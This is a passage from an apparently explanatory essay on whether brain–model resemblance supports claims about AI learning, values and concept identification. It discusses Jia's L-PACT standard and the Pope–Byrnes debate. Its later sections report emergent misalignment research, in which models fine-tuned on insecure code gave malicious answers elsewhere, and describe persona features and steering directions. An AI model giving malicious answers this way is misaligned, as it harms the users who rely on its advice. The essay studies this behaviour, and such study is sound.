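The calculation also stops before it reaches the human finding. A model might share the mechanism and still not show the finding, for example because it has so much more practice than people do. It might also show the finding without sharing the mechanism, perhaps by copying human errors from its training text. Write M for a shared mechanism and X for the finding:

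P(X) = P(M) × P(X given M) + (1 − P(M)) × P(X without M)

Suppose X appears in 90% of models that share the mechanism and 40% of models that don't. Before any evidence, the chance that the model shows X is 0.55. A high brain score raises it to 0.58, and passing the sharper test as well raises it to 0.74. Now suppose an experiment tests the model for X directly, and gives a positive result 90% of the time if X is there and 10% of the time if it isn't. A positive result would raise the chance from 0.55 to 0.92 without any brain data.

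Direct experiments are sometimes impossible, for example because the model does not exist yet or the finding concerns years of learning. In those cases, only indirect evidence is available, and the small ratio for a brain score matters most.

### An all-must-pass standard

Jia (2026), in *Do Language Models Align with Brains*, proposes a much stricter way of combining evidence, called L-PACT. It uses the word "correspondence" for any reproducible association between a model and brain recordings, and reserves "alignment" for associations that pass four tests:

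- **Prediction.** The model's activations predict held-out brain responses better than a simple baseline and better than the best of several severe controls, such as random features with the same number of dimensions or the model's own features shifted in time.
- **Relations.** The model's pattern of similarity to different brain sites resembles the pattern that a real brain site has.
- **Mechanism stripping.** Removing one candidate mechanism from the activations, such as surprisal or sentence boundaries, hurts the prediction of matching brain responses more than the prediction of others.
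- **Reliability.** The model's score comes close to the level at which brain recordings predict one another.

Each test gives a 1 or a 0, and so do a check against the severe controls and a check that the result replicates. Jia multiplies all six numbers, so a single zero makes the result zero, however high the prediction score is.

Jia applied the standard to six small language models, the largest with about 1.7 billion weights, and three main sets of brain recordings. None of the 146 combined results passed any of the four tests. Under looser rules, many results would have looked like alignment. More than half of the 2,304 comparisons of similarity patterns were positive before Jia subtracted the controls, as were 2,710 of the 4,320 stripping results.

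Jia also ran checks with a known answer to see whether the tests could be passed. An artificial signal planted in simulated data passed all four. One recording session from the Brain Treebank dataset, used in place of the language model, passed the test of relations against another session. On the podcast recordings, however, one person's brain did not pass that test against another's, so a language model's failure there is weak evidence against the model.

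There are other reasons to doubt that the analysis could have detected much. Only 35 of the 414 prediction results correlated positively with the brain recordings, although other teams have predicted the brain activity of podcast listeners from GPT-2 well above chance. One MEG dataset supplied 134 of the 146 combined results. The model also had to outperform the best of eight types of control, which would happen only one time in nine if the model and controls were equally good. Some controls retain real information about language, including one that swaps the labels of the model's layers. Jia acknowledges that severe controls can absorb variance that partly reflects genuine language processing, and that larger models might pass.

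In terms of the earlier calculation, requiring a model to pass every test makes success very informative and failure much less so. Suppose the four tests are independent, and a model passes each one 80% of the time if it has the shared mechanism and 20% of the time if it doesn't. A model with the mechanism would pass all four 41% of the time, and a model without it 0.16% of the time. Passing all four would raise the chance of a shared mechanism from 0.30 to 0.99. Learning only that the model failed at least one would lower it to 0.20, because most models with the mechanism would also fail at least one.

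The four tests aren't independent in L-PACT, so failing all of them is much weaker evidence than it would be if they were. A result can pass the stripping test only if it has already passed the prediction test, and Jia gives this as the reason all 4,320 stripping results failed. One insensitive step early in the analysis could therefore cause most of the later failures.

Judging each level of similarity separately is more useful than the overall verdict. Applying a finding about which distinctions people can make requires evidence that the model and the brain share information, and passing the prediction test alone may be enough. For a finding about transfer, even perfect results on all four tests would be incomplete evidence, because the tests only examine models whose weights are fixed.

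### Finding human concepts inside a model

AI safety researchers draw on the resemblance between brains and models in several ways, including in work on ontology identification, the problem of finding the things people care about within an AI system's own representation of the world. If brains and models represent the world alike, human concepts should be easier to locate in a model. One reason to expect similar representations is the idea that many kinds of learner settle on the same natural abstractions.

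Quintin Pope makes an argument of this kind in *My Objections to "We're All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"* (Pope, 2023). Pope is a proponent of shard theory, an approach to AI safety that emphasizes what AI training has in common with human learning within a lifetime. Yudkowsky, who has long warned that advanced AI will probably destroy humanity, had described human minds as a tiny corner of a vast space of possible minds. Pope replies that few learning processes can produce powerful minds, and that training on human text makes AI systems "even more similar to humans". He also expects them to have a concept of human values during training. He sees this as an advantage over evolution, which could not make people value reproductive success itself because our ancestors had no concept of it.

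The linking premise is that a model that resembles the brain has the same concepts as people, in a form researchers can find and rely on. The first half of this premise is fairly well supported. Encoding models still predict brain activity on held-out passages, and the experiment with drive and suppress sentences used a model's activations to choose sentences that changed brain responses in new people.

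The evidence for the second half is weaker. A model can contain information that doesn't shape its overall similarities, as with the roles in BERT's sentences. Most components of vision networks also appeared in only one network, so a model can have human-like concepts alongside many others. A researcher who looks for "honesty" in a model might find a feature that matches honesty in everyday examples but departs from it in unusual ones. Safety researchers worry about those unusual cases, and a brain score computed on ordinary stories doesn't test them. Together, the brain comparisons are only weak evidence for the kind of convergence that would make ontology identification easy.

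Researchers can also look for the concepts in the model itself, and have had some success. Part of the evidence comes from emergent misalignment, which Betley and colleagues discovered by accident in 2025. After they trained language models further on the narrow task of writing insecure code, the models also gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) reviews the attempts to explain this. One team used sparse autoencoders to compare activations before and after the extra training and found "misaligned persona features" that could steer the behavior. Another computed a direction by subtracting a model's activations under instructions to be kind from its activations under instructions to be evil, and found that narrow training shifted the model along that direction.

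These models therefore contain something close enough to the human idea of malice that researchers could locate and use it without brain scans. Changing a feature and observing the model's behavior is also a better test than decoding, which can pick up information that the model never uses. However, *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* objects that these methods depend on "subjectively defined manipulations" of a model's activations. People choose the prompts for "evil" and "kind", and the resulting direction might match the human concept only roughly.

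### Whether models learn as narrowly as people

The human finding on far transfer could support a reassuring argument about AI. If models were like people in this respect, training a model on one task would have little effect on its other abilities, and a company could do so without worrying about them.

This argument assumes either that practice changes a model the way it changes a person, or that models keep their skills as separate as people do. A brain score can't support the first assumption, since it doesn't measure learning. Experiments on learning give mixed evidence. Holton and colleagues' small networks showed transfer and interference in the same direction as people, but the effects were far larger. Han, Andreas and colleagues found that separate groups of neurons in language models support language and reasoning. This is some evidence for the second assumption, though skills that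 use separate neurons may not be learned separately.

Yudkowsky accepts that human abilities are specialized but draws the opposite conclusion about AI, that a powerful system might not have the same limits. In the interview that Pope criticizes, Yudkowsky says that people are "not fully general minds", since they are better at running and throwing than at programming. He then imagines a more general system that could reprogram itself for whatever unfamiliar task it met.

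Pope disputes the premise about people, arguing that evolution gave them a general learning process biased toward the abilities that mattered to their ancestors. Transformers are similarly general, since engineers designed them for language and then found that almost the same design could recognize images, process audio and navigate games. He says most of the difference between a vision transformer and a language model comes from their training data.

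Pope's examples concern how many things a learning process can learn, while far transfer concerns whether learning one thing helps with another. A person can learn both chess and law without the chess helping with the law. A transformer that learns language and another that learns images are evidence of a flexible design, but neither model's training helped the other. The breadth of a trained language model doesn't show whether far transfer occurred either, because its training text covered both chess and law. Further training, or fine-tuning, of a model that already has broad abilities is the closest counterpart to a few months of human practice.

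Emergent misalignment is direct evidence that narrow fine-tuning can have broad effects. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* reports that one analysis concluded broad misalignment is easier to induce than misalignment confined to the training task. A company could make a serious mistake by relying on the human finding to rule out side effects from a narrow dataset.

However, the human finding is about ability, while emergent misalignment is mainly a change in conduct. A model that gives malicious advice after training on insecure code has not necessarily improved at anything but writing such code. Far transfer of skills could be as rare in models as in people even though changes in conduct spread widely. Researchers could test this by fine-tuning one copy of a model on chess problems and another on an equal amount of some other demanding material, then comparing both on distant skills.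 The second copy would serve as the active control group does in studies of people, since almost any fine-tuning could change how a model handles a test.

### Pope and Byrnes on how values form

Pope uses the human case most ambitiously when he discusses values. In a 2023 interview on the podcast AXRP, he says the best way to align an AI is to have it form values, as far as possible, by the same process that forms them in people. Nobody can fully describe human values, he argues, so repeating the process that made them gives the best chance of preserving the features we don't know about. He compares this to copying a painting. A photograph reproduces only the details the camera records, but a second painter working by hand will also reproduce things nobody thought to measure, such as the texture of the brushstrokes.

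Pope thinks this is feasible because of a "startling degree of convergence" between deep learning and the brain. He argues that both learn mostly by predicting their input, then use a smaller amount of reinforcement learning, which strengthens behavior that earns a reward. Language models learn to predict text in a stage called pretraining, and most of their reinforcement learning comes afterwards. Pope cites a method that applies human preferences throughout pretraining as a step closer to the brain, whose reward system operates for a person's whole life.

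Pope's argument compares training processes rather than relying on brain scores, and training processes are the right thing to compare for a claim about how values form. When AXRP's host, Daniel Filan, asks whether people could learn about AI by introspection, Pope answers that introspection operates at the level of activations, while what matters is how training changes the weights. The same objection applies to citing matching activations in support of his view.

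The linking premise, then, is that people and language models form values by the same process. Pope's evidence is that their objectives are similar, but learners with the same objective can respond differently to the next lesson, as in the example of the two learners who read financial news and then geography. His analogy with painting also makes small differences more important. If nobody knows which features of the human process preserve the unmeasured parts of human values, nobody can be sure that a process that lacks some of those features will preserve those parts.

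Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies the brain's reward system, argues that several features are missing. In their 2023 essay "AI is easy to control", Pope and Nora Belrose pointed out that parents and society succeed fairly well in passing on their values with crude tools such as role models, rewards and punishments. Byrnes (2023), in *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose*, replies that this fails to separate two explanations, one in which society shapes children into decent adults and another in which evolution gave people innate drives to fit in and to imitate those they admire. Byrnes leans toward the second, and thinks that crediting upbringing for kind adults is almost as odd as crediting it for four-chambered hearts.

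If Byrnes is right, human value learning depends on a reward system that language models lack. Developers commonly adjust a model with reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which a reward function learned from people's judgments favors some answers over others. Byrnes points out that this function approximates adults' preferences, not the innate drives from which those preferences grew. For example, the innate drive behind laughter probably involves hormones and signals in the hypothalamus, a small structure deep in the brain, and has little in common with an adult's sense of humor. Human feedback captures something like the sense of humor. Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience* lends some support to this emphasis on reward. It argues that training signals are the least explored ingredient of modern AI, and that the brain probably evolved many specialized ones.

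In a later essay, *Foom & Doom 2*, Byrnes also calls pretraining "profoundly disanalogous" to the way brains work. A language model that learns to expect a word in some context will also produce that word in that context. A person who watches someone skateboard learns what skateboarding looks like, but takes it up only if they want to, which may depend on whether they admire or despise the skateboarder. The connections in a person's brain also change as they think through a problem, while a language model's weights normally stay fixed as it works on an answer.

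Byrnes illustrates how much of a model's ability comes from imitation with partly made-up numbers for the chance that a model outputs a correct proof of a difficult theorem. The chance is 10⁻⁵⁰ with random weights, 0.1% after pretraining, 1% after human feedback and 30% after further reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. Measured in doublings, pretraining accounts for about 156 of the 164 between the first figure and the last. A skeptic could object that starting from random weights makes any later stage look small, and that going from 0.1% to 30% turns a useless tool into a useful one. Byrnes expects the balance to shift toward reinforcement learning as developers use more of it.

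Byrnes agrees with Pope that many of the optimistic claims would be plausible if future AI is trained like today's language models, but he expects a different kind of system that learns mainly from reward. He thinks such a system would learn more like the brain yet be more dangerous, because it would lack both human social drives and the human-like habits that models learn from text. A commenter on Byrnes's essay answers that the optimistic arguments hold in a wide range of cases, as long as developers can optimize a system's internals directly. This argument relies on a difference between AI systems and people, since parents cannot directly adjust a child's synapses.

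On Byrnes's view, findings about human values would carry over to a model only if it had similar rewards as well as a similar way of learning. Byrnes maintains that nobody yet knows which human drives are behind compassion.

### What emergent misalignment adds

Pope draws a general lesson about values from how people come to like ice cream. Eating it activates their reward circuits, and they then seek it out. He concludes that a learner rewarded for doing something will tend to do similar things in the future, and that developers should avoid rewarding AI systems for bad actions, though he adds that this isn't easy in practice.

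People and language models can differ in which behaviors they treat as similar. To a programmer, the behaviors most similar to writing insecure code are other kinds of careless programming. But the models that Betley and colleagues trained to write insecure code also gave malicious replies in ordinary conversation, a result known as emergent misalignment. The human finding that learning spreads to similar behaviors holds in a general form, but it wasn't enough to predict which behaviors would change along with the trained one.

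The persona explanations fit Byrnes's account of language models fairly well. He describes the training after pretraining as mostly favoring some patterns that the model already has over others. A model that has read about many malicious characters can move toward one of them when its training examples look like the work of such a character. This differs from the way a child slowly acquires bad values through experience, even if the resulting behavior looks similar. Models could still generalize in human-like ways, because the characters come from human writing. Experiments on models can't settle whether people would generalize in the same way. That would take a study in which people practised a narrow form of wrongdoing and researchers then measured their conduct in other situations.

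A model's own activations look more promising than the human analogy for predicting what that model will do. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment*, found that narrow fine-tuning misaligned models broadly, but more on some questions than others. The activations a question produced before fine-tuning could predict how well aligned the model's answers to it would be afterwards. Training examples and test questions also shifted the activations in related directions, with moderate to high overlap. They tried several training schedules and found no strong cases where one led to better broad alignment while teaching the narrow task equally well.

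These results support a more defensible use of representational similarity. If a model represents two situations similarly before training, what it learns about one may carry over to the other, and researchers can check this in the model whose behavior they want to predict. They then need to assume that similar representations lead to similar generalization only within one system, with the same weights and learning rule, rather than between a brain and a model.
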